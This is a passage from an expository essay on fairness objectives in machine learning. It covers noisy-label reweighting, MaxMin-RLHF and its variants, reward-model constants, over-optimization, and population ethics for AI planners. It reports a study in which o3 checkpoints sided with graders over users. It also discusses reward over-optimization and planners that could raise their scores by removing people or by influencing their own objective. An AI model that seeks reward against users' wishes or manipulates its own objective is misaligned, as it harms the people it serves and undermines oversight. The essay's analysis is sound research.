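When estimates are made this way, better models can reveal disadvantage that was hidden in the excess risk. If a new kind of model could reduce the clinic's error to 12% using blood pressure alone, the excess risk of a model with a 31% error there would rise from 1 point to 19, and the clinic would become the priority. Better models cannot reveal disadvantage where the data lack the necessary information.

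Some recent methods deal with wrong labels directly. Jo and colleagues use a small set of trusted examples with correct labels, and give a training example more weight if it resembles trusted examples from rare groups with the same label. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets little weight. With 30% of labels flipped, this kept worst-group accuracy at 85.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 52.2% for worst-group training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a carefully labeled set to learn its weights. Almost all the mislabeled minority examples ended up with weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside that set were wrong.

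Correcting labels automatically is riskier when the mistakes are concentrated in small groups. Jo and colleagues tested an earlier method that corrects labels using similar examples. When they raised the share of wrong labels in the Waterbirds minority groups from 10% to 60%, leaving the other groups clean, the earlier method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Their own method still reached 78.3%, but it needs trusted examples from the rare groups, for which correct labels may be hardest to get.

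## Training language models for the least satisfied group

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to give answers that people would choose. When people want different things, this training tends to favor the majority. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains a language model for whichever group its current answers satisfy least. Like the worst-group training of classifiers, it applies maximin to groups. But comparisons between answers don't reveal which of two groups is less satisfied, because they provide no fixed point like the error rate of zero that a perfect classifier has in every correctly labeled group.

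### One reward model for everybody

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that score highly.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to some prompt, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

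$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

In the last step, developers train the model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move apart.

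According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a single reward model that is flexible enough and has unlimited data combines conflicting preferences by ranking each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This ranking can hide a good compromise. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every comparison splits evenly, so a single reward model scores all three answers equally. With a separate reward model for each half, max-min can choose B, which gives everyone 0.5.

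A single reward model predicts a minority's choices less accurately when the minority is small. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, each on the combined choices of two simulated groups. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices and 42% of the smaller group's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

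### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues first sort annotators into groups and then train the language model:

1. They choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. They assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's recorded choices most likely.
3. They retrain each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, then repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
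4. They calculate the average reward that each group's reward model gives the language model's current answers, and find the lowest.
5. They adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, minus the drift penalty, and return to step 4.

The objective is

$$\max_\pi \left\{ \min_u \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \right\},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$.

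Sorting annotators into groups requires several comparisons from each annotator. If everyone makes only one comparison and the answers split evenly, nobody can tell two opposed groups from one undecided population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way comparisons can provide too little information to separate hidden groups, which is a reason to collect richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons.

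Sorting raters into groups can help even when the sorting is imperfect. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. The researchers' clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an agreement score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a separate reward model for each cluster still raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, and every group gained. The researchers did not train a language model with these rewards.

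### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first used GPT-2, a small and already old model, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy test for max-min because a single review can satisfy both groups.

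They then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The sorting procedure put every simulated user in the right group after four rounds. For each group in three pairs, the table shows how often GPT-4, judging by that group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
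| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for every group than the two single-reward models in the table. In each pair, a single-reward model trained with a majority two or six times the size of the minority did slightly better for the majority but worse for the minority. The users in MaxMin-RLHF's training data seem to have come from equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where most of the differences are small. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

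### When the minority has few annotators

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the annotators shrank. The minority needed a share of about 20%, the share used in the original experiment, to reach rough parity with the majority.

This is probably because each reward model learns only from its own group. A minority with 1% of the comparisons gets a poor reward model, and the max-min objective may then rely on that model most. Splitting annotators into finer groups makes this worse. Each estimate then rests on fewer people, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out.

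Mukherjee and colleagues propose sharing part of the reward model across groups. A shared layer, trained on everybody's comparisons, scores each answer on a few traits, such as brevity. Each group has its own weights for these traits, so the minority's few comparisons have to determine only its weights.

They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the new film review test, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mixture of positive sentiment and brevity. In mathematics, both groups cared about correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred detailed ones. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row shows a max-min model trained on the true scores instead of learned rewards.

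| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing for minorities of 15% and 20%, perhaps because separate models fit a group's preferences more closely once there is enough data.

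The majority also suffered when the minority's reward model was poor. With a 1% minority in the film review test, the majority scored 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF, 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.848 with true scores. Both groups were worse off under MaxMin-RLHF than under SharedRep-RLHF, so MaxMin-RLHF did not simply take from the majority to give to the minority.

A third test, on chatbot dialogue, was less favorable to the repair. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority already had the lower score, so the result was worse by the max-min standard. But the scores came from two pretrained reward models whose zero points may be arbitrary, so it isn't clear that the majority was worse off than the minority.

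Mukherjee and colleagues also give a theoretical bound in which the error in a group's rewards depends on the total number of comparisons, however few come from that group. This seems too optimistic, because nobody could know the minority's weights if it supplied no comparisons. Zhong and colleagues study a similar shared model and give a more plausible bound. In their bound, other parties' data make the shared traits easier to learn, but each party still needs enough comparisons of its own to determine its weights.

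### Comparisons do not fix the zero point

Even perfect reward models would leave a deeper problem, because comparisons only measure differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards has no observable effect, but it can change which group has the lowest reward.

Suppose a model can give two answers. Answer 1 gives group A a reward of 2 and group B a reward of 0. Answer 2 gives group A a reward of 0 and group B a reward of 1. If the model gives answer 1 with probability $p$, the average rewards are $2p$ for A and $1-p$ for B. Without the drift penalty, the max-min solution is $p = 1/3$, where the two averages are equal.

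Adding a constant to both of B's rewards changes nobody's preferences, but it can change what max-min does. If we add 1, B still chooses answer 2 over answer 1 73% of the time, but B's average reward becomes $2-p$, so max-min sets $p = 2/3$. If we add 3, B's reward is above A's whatever the model does, so max-min always gives answer 1.

| Constant added | Answer 1, sum of rewards | Answer 1, sum of logarithms | Answer 1, max-min |
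|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 to both groups | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| 1 to B only | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 to B only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A utilitarian sum avoids the problem, as it does with noisy labels. Max-min is unaffected only if every group gets the same constant, and the sum of logarithms can be affected even then.

The drift penalty does not remove the problem. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 1$, adding 0, 1 or 3 to B's rewards leads to a probability of 33%, 67% or 88%, respectively. More comparisons don't help either, because they only measure the same differences more precisely.

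### How published methods set the constants

The two algorithms in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper contain no step that sets the constants. In practice, these constants depend on how the developers initialize and train each reward model. Two reward models that start from the same network may end up with similar constants, but nothing guarantees it.

Zhong and colleagues give party $m$'s reward for an answer as $\theta_m \cdot \phi + C_0$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the answer, $\theta_m$ contains the party's weights, and $C_0$ is the same for everyone. They acknowledge that $C_0$ cancels out of every comparison but can change which policy is best. It can do so under the sum of logarithms but not under max-min, because adding the same constant to every party's reward doesn't change who is lowest.

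But using the same $C_0$ does not make the parties' rewards comparable. If we add the same vector $v$ to every answer's description, each party's comparisons between answers stay the same, but party $m$'s rewards all rise by $\theta_m \cdot v$, which differs between parties. The choice of description therefore helps determine who counts as worst-off. The linear model in Mukherjee and colleagues' theory has the same problem.

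Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, handle the constants by assuming that all rewards have the same average under some known base policy. In our example, suppose the base policy gives answer 1 with probability $q$. Max-min then compares the groups' gains over the base policy, which are $2(p-q)$ for A and $q-p$ for B. Any change makes one group's gain negative, so max-min keeps $p = q$. Each group can in effect veto changes from the base policy, even if that policy took no account of that group's preferences.

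Another approach is to measure each group's shortfall from the best it could get, as Mo and colleagues do for statistical models. This also cancels the constants but leads to a different choice.

| What the groups are assumed to share | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|
| The same reward from their worst answer | 33% |
| The same average reward from a model that picks each answer half the time | 50% |
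| The same reward from their best answer | 67% |

Each convention is a judgment about when two groups are equally well off, and we cannot determine from the comparisons which judgment is right. A developer who trains with max-min without choosing a convention still adopts one unintentionally.

Richer preference data may still not show which group is least satisfied. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly people prefer one answer by how long they take to choose. On simulated data and real choices about money over time, this recovered average preferences where choices alone left a lasting bias. But the strength of a preference is a difference between two answers, not a level of satisfaction. It could help put groups' gains and losses in common units, as a utilitarian sum requires, but it doesn't show which group is worse off.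 Asking people how satisfied they are would measure that directly, if different groups used the rating scale in the same way.

The missing zero may also have affected the 2025 experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the true scores a definite zero, but the reward models were trained only on which answer scored higher. Part of the gap between the learned and true-score results may therefore come from wrong constants rather than scarce data.

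### A lemma about the worst-off group

Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that seems to identify the worst-off group without any constants. For each group, they consider the distribution of answers that would be best for that group alone, given the drift penalty:

$$\nu_u(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r_u(y)/\beta}}{Z_u},$$

where $Z_u$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose distribution has the highest entropy, which means that it is the most spread out.

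This can't be true in general. Adding a constant to a group's rewards multiplies the numerator and $Z_u$ by the same factor, so the distribution and its entropy stay the same. But the constant can change which group has the lowest reward. In the two-answer example, with a 50-50 starting model and $\beta = 1$, A's entropy is 0.37 and B's is 0.58. The lemma therefore implies that B is worst-off, whatever the constants. But if we add 3 to B's rewards, B gets at least 3 and A gets at most 2, so A is worst-off.

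The proof goes wrong in two places. For a single prompt, group $u$'s average reward minus the penalty equals

$$\beta \ln Z_u - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u).$$

The proof drops the first term, although it differs between groups and contains the group's constant. That term is the best result the group could get, so dropping it changes the objective to minimizing the largest shortfall of any group from its own best. The proof then treats the average of $-\ln \nu_u$ under the trained model as the entropy of $\nu_u$. The two are equal when the trained model matches $\nu_u$, but usually not otherwise.

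Using entropy to find the worst-off group would tend to select the group with the weakest preferences. A group with strong preferences would have low entropy even if the model always gave it the answer it disliked. Random labeling errors would also make a group look worse off. If we flip 30% of A's labels, A appears to choose answer 1 only 65% of the time instead of 88%. Its estimated reward gap shrinks from 2 to 0.63, and its entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.65, above B's. Wu and Bodhwani warn that high entropy can reflect either real disagreement or uncertainty.

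The flaw undermines the paper's guarantee about how many comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, because the proof uses the lemma. The experimental results aren't affected, since SharedRep-RLHF compares estimated rewards, not entropies.

### What happens when training pushes harder

Lambert calls a learned reward at best a proxy and warns that training a model to maximize it is prone to over-optimization. The model then scores higher on the reward without getting better at pleasing people. One familiar symptom is a bias toward long answers.

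Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimization can turn a small mistake in the rewards into a large change in behavior. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher by mistake. With $\beta = 1$, training raises that answer's probability from 50% to about 52%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, it rises to 88%.

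In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell. Over-optimization was milder when the smaller models had more training data. This suggests that a minority's reward model, trained on fewer comparisons, will become misleading sooner than the majority's.

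Training may also change what a model tries to do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The study did not involve max-min training, but if the same tendency appeared there, a model might learn to satisfy the lowest-scoring group's reward model even when it could tell that the group wanted something else.

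### Max-min compared with averaging

The MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF experiments do not directly test whether over-optimization is worse under max-min than under averaging. Testing this would require training models with each objective on the same learned rewards, weakening the drift penalty step by step, and tracking each group's true satisfaction. Mukherjee and colleagues used one penalty strength throughout and compared two max-min methods.

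A simple model gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose an optimizer chooses among a thousand answers. Each group's true rewards vary across the answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups' tastes are unrelated. The majority's reward model is exact. We compare two ways of choosing. One picks the answer with the highest average reward, and the other picks the best answer for the minority alone, as max-min does if the minority's estimated reward is lower than the majority's for every answer.

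| Minority's reward model | Averaging, each group | Max-min, minority | Max-min, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Errors with standard deviation 2 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0 |

With exact rewards, max-min gives the minority 0.95 more reward than averaging does. With errors in the rewards, this advantage shrinks to 0.13, while the majority still loses 1.32. The minority's estimated reward from the chosen answer is about 7.2, so training would appear to be going very well. In this model, searching more answers still raises the minority's true reward a little, because the errors are random and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that with real reward models, searching more answers can lower the true reward.

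In other cases, max-min gives some protection against errors in the reward models. Suppose a useless answer has a true reward of 0 for both groups, but the minority's reward model mistakenly gives it 10. A good answer gets 2 from both groups' models. Averaging picks the useless answer, by 5 to 2. Max-min picks the good one, because the useless answer's lowest reward is 0. Coste and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several reward models on the same preferences, scored each answer by the lowest of their rewards, and found less over-optimization than with a single reward model.

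That protection depends on the constants. If all the minority's rewards are 5 lower, the useless answer gives the groups estimated rewards of 5 and 0, and the good answer gives −3 and 2, so max-min picks the useless answer too. Taking the lowest reward protects against overestimates for groups that already look satisfied, but not against errors for the group that looks worst-off. When that group is a small minority, its reward model is probably the least accurate.

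Developers can also lower each reward estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which discourages the model from giving answers unlike the ones people have compared. Zhong and colleagues' margins depend on how well each party's comparisons cover the relevant answers, which can change who counts as worst-off. If a minority's estimated reward is 1.0 with a margin of 0.8, and the majority's is 0.5 with a margin of 0.1, the minority becomes the worst-off, at 0.2 against 0.4. Training then concentrates on the group whose wishes are least certain. Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the same margin from every group's reward, which keeps the groups in the same order but does not account for how much less is known about a small minority.

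## An AI planner that can change who exists and whose welfare counts

Training a language model for its least satisfied group starts from a fixed list of groups. An AI system that ran a whole economy could change that list, because its decisions would affect how many people are born, how long they live and whether anyone builds minds that run on computers. Its objective would have to rank populations of different sizes, and somebody would have to decide which beings to include.

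### A planner that maximizes social welfare

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an economy run by transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their most hopeful scenario, such a system takes over society's main decisions and maximizes human welfare, choosing how much people consume and how much to invest. Their general formula for its objective is

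$$\int_0^\infty M(t)\, N(t)^{\nu}\, u\big(\left[c_1(t)^{\mu} + \dots + c_N(t)^{\mu}\right]^{1/\mu}\big)\, e^{-\rho t}\, dt.$$

Here $c_i(t)$ is person $i$'s consumption at time $t$, $N$ is the number of people, $u$ turns consumption into utility, $\rho$ is a discount rate, and $M(t)$ is the probability that humanity survives until $t$. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much population size counts. The parameter $\mu$ sets the aversion to inequality and plays the role of $1-\gamma$ in the Atkinson function. Growiec and Prettner name three special cases:

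- Benthamite ($\mu = 1$, $\nu = 1$): the planner cares about both utility and the number of people.
- Millian ($\mu = 1$, $\nu = 0$): the planner cares about average utility.
- Rawlsian ($\mu \to -\infty$, $\nu = 0$): the planner cares only about the person who consumes least.

As $\mu$ falls toward the Rawlsian limit, the bracket approaches the smallest consumption level. If two people consume 2 and 8, the bracket equals 1.6 at $\mu = -1$, 1.94 at $\mu = -2$ and almost exactly 2 at $\mu = -10$.

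Growiec and Prettner argue that these objectives would lead to very different outcomes if the planner could freely redistribute consumption and control the population. A Benthamite planner would create an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living. A Millian planner would keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. They discuss the Rawlsian planner only for a constant population, where it redistributes until everyone consumes the same amount. Any conclusion about a Rawlsian planner that also chooses the population is an inference from the formula.

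The formula needs some repair before anyone could use it that way. Its bracket sums over people without dividing by $N$, which doesn't matter when comparing distributions among a fixed number of people. But at $\mu = -1$, two people who each consume 10 give a bracket of 5, while four such people give 2.5. With $\nu = 0$, the planner would score higher with fewer people even if each person's consumption stayed the same. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives 10 in both cases.

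The formula also takes the minimum at each moment and adds these minimums up over time. Suppose two people consume 1 and 9 this year, then 9 and 1 next year, so that each consumes 10 in total. Without discounting, a Rawlsian planner would prefer to give each of them 2 per year, because this raises the yearly minimum from 1 to 2, even though each person would then consume only 4 in total.

A more serious problem is that a Rawlsian planner could raise its score by ending humanity. Growiec and Prettner assume that utility is never negative while people live and is zero after extinction. For a Rawlsian planner, that assumption has to hold for the worst-off person. With logarithmic utility, if that person consumes half the amount at which utility is zero, the score at that moment is −0.69, however well everyone else lives. If the planner could not help this person, extinction would raise the score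 to zero.

### Removing people and adding them

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considered and rejected a max-min objective for AI. In his design, an AI learns a detailed model of the world and asks the simulated people in it to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. It then pursues futures with a high average rating. Replacing the average with the lowest rating would be closer to Rawls, but one inconsolable person could then keep the score low whatever the AI did.

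This version has no good way to handle deaths. If the system counts a dead person as 0, it can no longer raise the lowest rating. If it drops the dead from the list, it may cause the deaths of people who give low ratings. Hibbard therefore preferred an average of concavely transformed ratings, in which the dead count as 0. He also restricted the list to people who exist at present, so that the system would gain nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

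If three people have welfare levels (2, 8, 9), removing the worst-off person raises the maximin score from 2 to 8. Curing that person, so that the levels become (8, 8, 9), gives the same score, so a maximin planner is indifferent between removing and curing them.

Leximin can prefer removing a person to helping them, which is worse than indifference. A natural way to apply it to populations of different sizes is to compare their lowest welfare levels, then their second lowest if those tie, and so on until one list runs out. This ranks (8, 9) above (8, 8, 9), because the second-lowest level is 9 instead of 8. A planner with two people at 8 and 9 would therefore rather remove a worse-off third person than raise them to 8, or even to 8.9. It would then gain by removing the person at 8 as well.

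If the planner counts the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives, it has no reason to kill the worst-off. Killing them does not remove their lives from the count, and someone at level 2 who dies early might end up at 1.5, which lowers the score. The planner still has a reason to prevent the births of people who would be worse off than others. Growiec and Prettner's formula counts only the people alive at each moment, so it lacks even this protection against killing.

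Prioritarian sums fail differently. At $\gamma = 2$, the Atkinson function gives a life at level $w$ the value $-1/w$. The minus sign doesn't affect rankings in a fixed population, where only differences matter, but when the population can vary, every added person lowers the total. Adding someone at level 100 lowers it by 0.01, for example, so an empty world gets the highest possible score, zero.

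Removing the worst-off person also raises the total more than any cure would. Welfare levels of (2, 8, 9) give a total of −0.736. Raising the first person to 8 increases it to −0.361, and removing them increases it to −0.236. Even raising them to a million would increase the total slightly less than removal. The same holds for every $\gamma$ above 1, including the values of about 9 and 11 from the health surveys.

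When $\gamma$ is below 1, each life adds a positive amount to the score, so the planner has the opposite incentive. If the score sums the square roots of people's well-being ($\gamma = 0.5$), ten billion people at level 100 score $10 \times 10 = 100$ billion. Slightly more than 100 billion people at level 1 score higher, although their total well-being is only about a tenth as large.

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with very good lives. Total utilitarianism also implies this, but only if the larger population has more than a trillion people at level 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the prioritarian version the Super-repugnant Conclusion, because the larger population can rank higher even with less total well-being. The stronger the priority, the fewer people are needed.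 At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 16 billion at level 1 are enough.

A planner could arrive at such a population by ordinary optimization. Suppose it has 1,000 billion units of resources, and each life needs one unit to reach level 0 and one more for every level above that. The square-root sum is highest with 500 billion people at level 1. Suppose the planner then discovers how to support a life at level 0 with a tenth of a unit. The sum is now highest with 5,000 billion people at level 0.1. The discovery could have made everyone better off, but under this objective it leads to ten times as many people, each at a tenth of the previous level.

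Prioritarian sums weigh miserable lives more heavily against happy ones than utilitarian sums do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding a life at welfare $-w$ lowers the prioritarian score by more than adding a life at $w$ raises it. With $g(w) = 1 - e^{-w/10}$, for example, it takes three new lives at 10 to make up for one new life at −10.

### Critical levels, averages and existing people

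One repair is to choose a critical level $l$ above zero and count a life as an improvement only if it is better than that. The score becomes

$$[g(w_1) - g(l)] + \dots + [g(w_N) - g(l)].$$

With square roots and a critical level of $l = 5$, each person at level 1 lowers the score by 1.24, so no number of them can outscore ten billion people at level 100. About 364 billion people at level 6 can, but their lives are at least above the critical level.

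Lives that are worth living but fall below the critical level count against the outcome. Adding ten people at level 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the score by 2.36. Adding one person at level 0 lowers it by 2.24, so the planner would rather add that person, who has nothing to live for. A higher critical level makes the winning populations better off, but it also makes more good lives count against the outcome.

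Average prioritarianism divides the sum by the number of people. It ranks ten billion people at 100 above any number at 1, because the average square root is 10 for the first population and 1 for the second. But adding a person with a below-average life lowers the score. Starting from ten people at 100, adding one person at level 0 gives an average of 9.09, while adding 200 people at 81 gives 9.05, so the planner would rather add one bad life than 200 very good ones.

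The table applies five rules to three choices. "Yes" means that the rule ranks the change as an improvement.

| Rule | Remove the person at 2 from (2, 8, 9) | Add a person at 100 to (2, 8, 9) | Replace 10 billion people at 100 with 101 billion at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Tie | No |
| Atkinson sum, γ = 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Square-root sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Square-root sum, critical level 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
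| Average square root | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the square-root sum keeps the person at 2, and it is also the only one that reaches the Super-repugnant Conclusion.

The planner might instead count only people who exist in every option, so that nobody's life counts for or against creating them. This removes the incentive to fill the world with people at level 1, but also any objection to creating people whose lives are miserable. Large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, so almost nobody in later generations exists in every option. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict view of this kind would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. A modified view could count miserable possible people but not happy ones. But if some lives will always turn out badly, that view suggests it would be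 better for people to stop having children.

Hibbard's fixed list is a practical version of this restriction. He recognized that the list would go out of date and proposed that the people on it periodically decide who else belongs there. A planner that could influence their decision would have some control over its own objective.

Parfit once proposed setting aside cases where different people would exist depending on the choice, because he thought prioritarianism could not be applied in them. A planner whose policies affect births can't wait, as a philosopher can, for another principle. It has to rank the options somehow or leave the decision to someone else.

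There may be no repair that avoids every problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) summarizes a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, and another is that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives. Leximin has a third, Extreme Priority, the implication that no number of new, excellent lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it.

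### Mice and other animals

The welfare levels discussed so far have all belonged to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also limits its account of prioritarianism to human beings, but it calls the extension to animals a topic of great importance. It cites Peter Vallentyne's work on equality and animals and Nils Holtug's on priority and animals.

Vallentyne starts by assuming that well-being matters equally whoever has it. Even a thriving mouse probably has far less well-being than most people, because it has a short life and limited mental capacities. Mice are therefore among the worst-off. If resources could improve their lives, a view that favors equality would require moving vast amounts from people to mice. Vallentyne regards this as a problem for such views.

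Pacheco Faria (2014), in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*, accepts much of what Vallentyne finds troubling. She argues that consistent egalitarians and prioritarians must give priority to animals' interests, since animals are the worst-off. This seems right if well-being is comparable across species and nothing else distinguishes animals' claims from people's. How much help is required then depends on the rule. If a person's well-being is 60 and a mouse's is 1, a prioritarian rule gives a small gain to the mouse about 8 times the weight of an equal gain to the person when $\gamma = 0.5$, 60 times when $\gamma = 1$ and 3,600 times when $\gamma = 2$. Leximin would give the mouse absolute priority.

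A mouse's limited capacity for well-being offers people some protection. If no mouse's well-being can rise above 2, a planner following leximin can do nothing more for mice once they all reach 2. But with better veterinary medicine, the planner could keep finding small improvements below that limit, and it would have many other species to consider.

One could instead measure each being against its own potential. A mouse at 8 out of a possible 10 would then count as better off than a person at 40 out of a possible 100. This makes the choice of reference point decisive, as it was for the solar panels. It also gives the planner a way to cheat, because reducing the person's potential to 50 would raise their score from 40% to 80% without improving their life.

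Another option is to give animals' interests less weight. Shulman and Bostrom describe a proposal by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to weight interests by a being's moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities. A prioritarian sum can include such weights. If a mouse's status is a tenth of a person's, the weight of its gain at $\gamma = 1$ falls from 60 times the person's to 6 times. Leximin can't use these weights because it never weighs one gain against another. Multiplying the mouse's level by a tenth would only make the mouse look worse off.

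Leaving animals' welfare out of the objective avoids the transfer. But a planner that counted only people would have no reason to avoid harming animals if people gained anything from it.

### Digital minds

The set of beings whose welfare counts could also include minds that run on computers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some of these minds could turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans can. They might cost little to run, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and feel pleasure more often or more intensely than people can. Once such minds existed, a simple utilitarian planner would transfer all resources to them, even if humanity perished.

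Leximin does not protect people from this if the planner can choose who exists. In a fixed population, happy digital minds would be near the top of the ranking, so the planner would give them nothing while it could still help a person who was worse off. But suppose the planner can replace any person with ten digital minds, each with 100 times that person's well-being. Replacing the person at 2 in (2, 8, 9) raises the minimum to 8, and further replacements raise it again. Each replacement is an improvement under all five rules in the table, until no people are left.

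Digital minds could also be very badly off. Shulman and Bostrom think competition might drive wages down to what it costs to run a digital mind, and that owners might often erase old minds to make room for newer ones. Minds that could have lived for centuries might therefore exist for only hours. Measured by lifetime well-being, they could be among the worst-off beings, and leximin would then put extending their lives ahead of everything people wanted.

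Copying makes the demand hard to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if new digital minds had the same claim to a basic income as people, their numbers could quickly exhaust the budget, and an equal payment would fall below what a person needs to survive. They suggest that a society might limit the creation of digital minds, just as it would probably limit human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes. A leximin planner that controlled the creation of minds would impose such limits itself, because adding a badly off mind makes the outcome rank lower, but it could not do so if other people controlled the computers.

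Those people might deliberately exploit the planner. This is an inference from how leximin works, and Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss it. Suppose somebody creates a digital mind at level −100 and offers to raise it to −99 in return for a city's electricity supply. If nobody in the city would fall as low as −99, a leximin planner that compares only these two outcomes accepts. The mind is still the worst-off being in the world, so its creator can make another demand. A utilitarian planner would accept only if the city lost less than one unit of well-being in total.

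A prioritarian planner will accept only a finite loss to others in exchange for helping the mind, but that loss can be enormous. With $g(w) = 1 - e^{-w/10}$, raising the mind from −100 to −99 outweighs taking one unit from each of nearly three million people at level 50.

A planner that looks further ahead might predict that giving in to blackmail encourages people to create more miserable minds. If a reputation for refusing would prevent enough of them, even leximin could favor refusal. But that reputation would deter only blackmailers who respond to incentives. A more capable planner might also take over the computer and rescue the mind. But a blackmailer could also succeed without a real victim by using a program that convincingly reported a welfare level of −100, much as false zeros could have moved families to the front of the line in Colombia.

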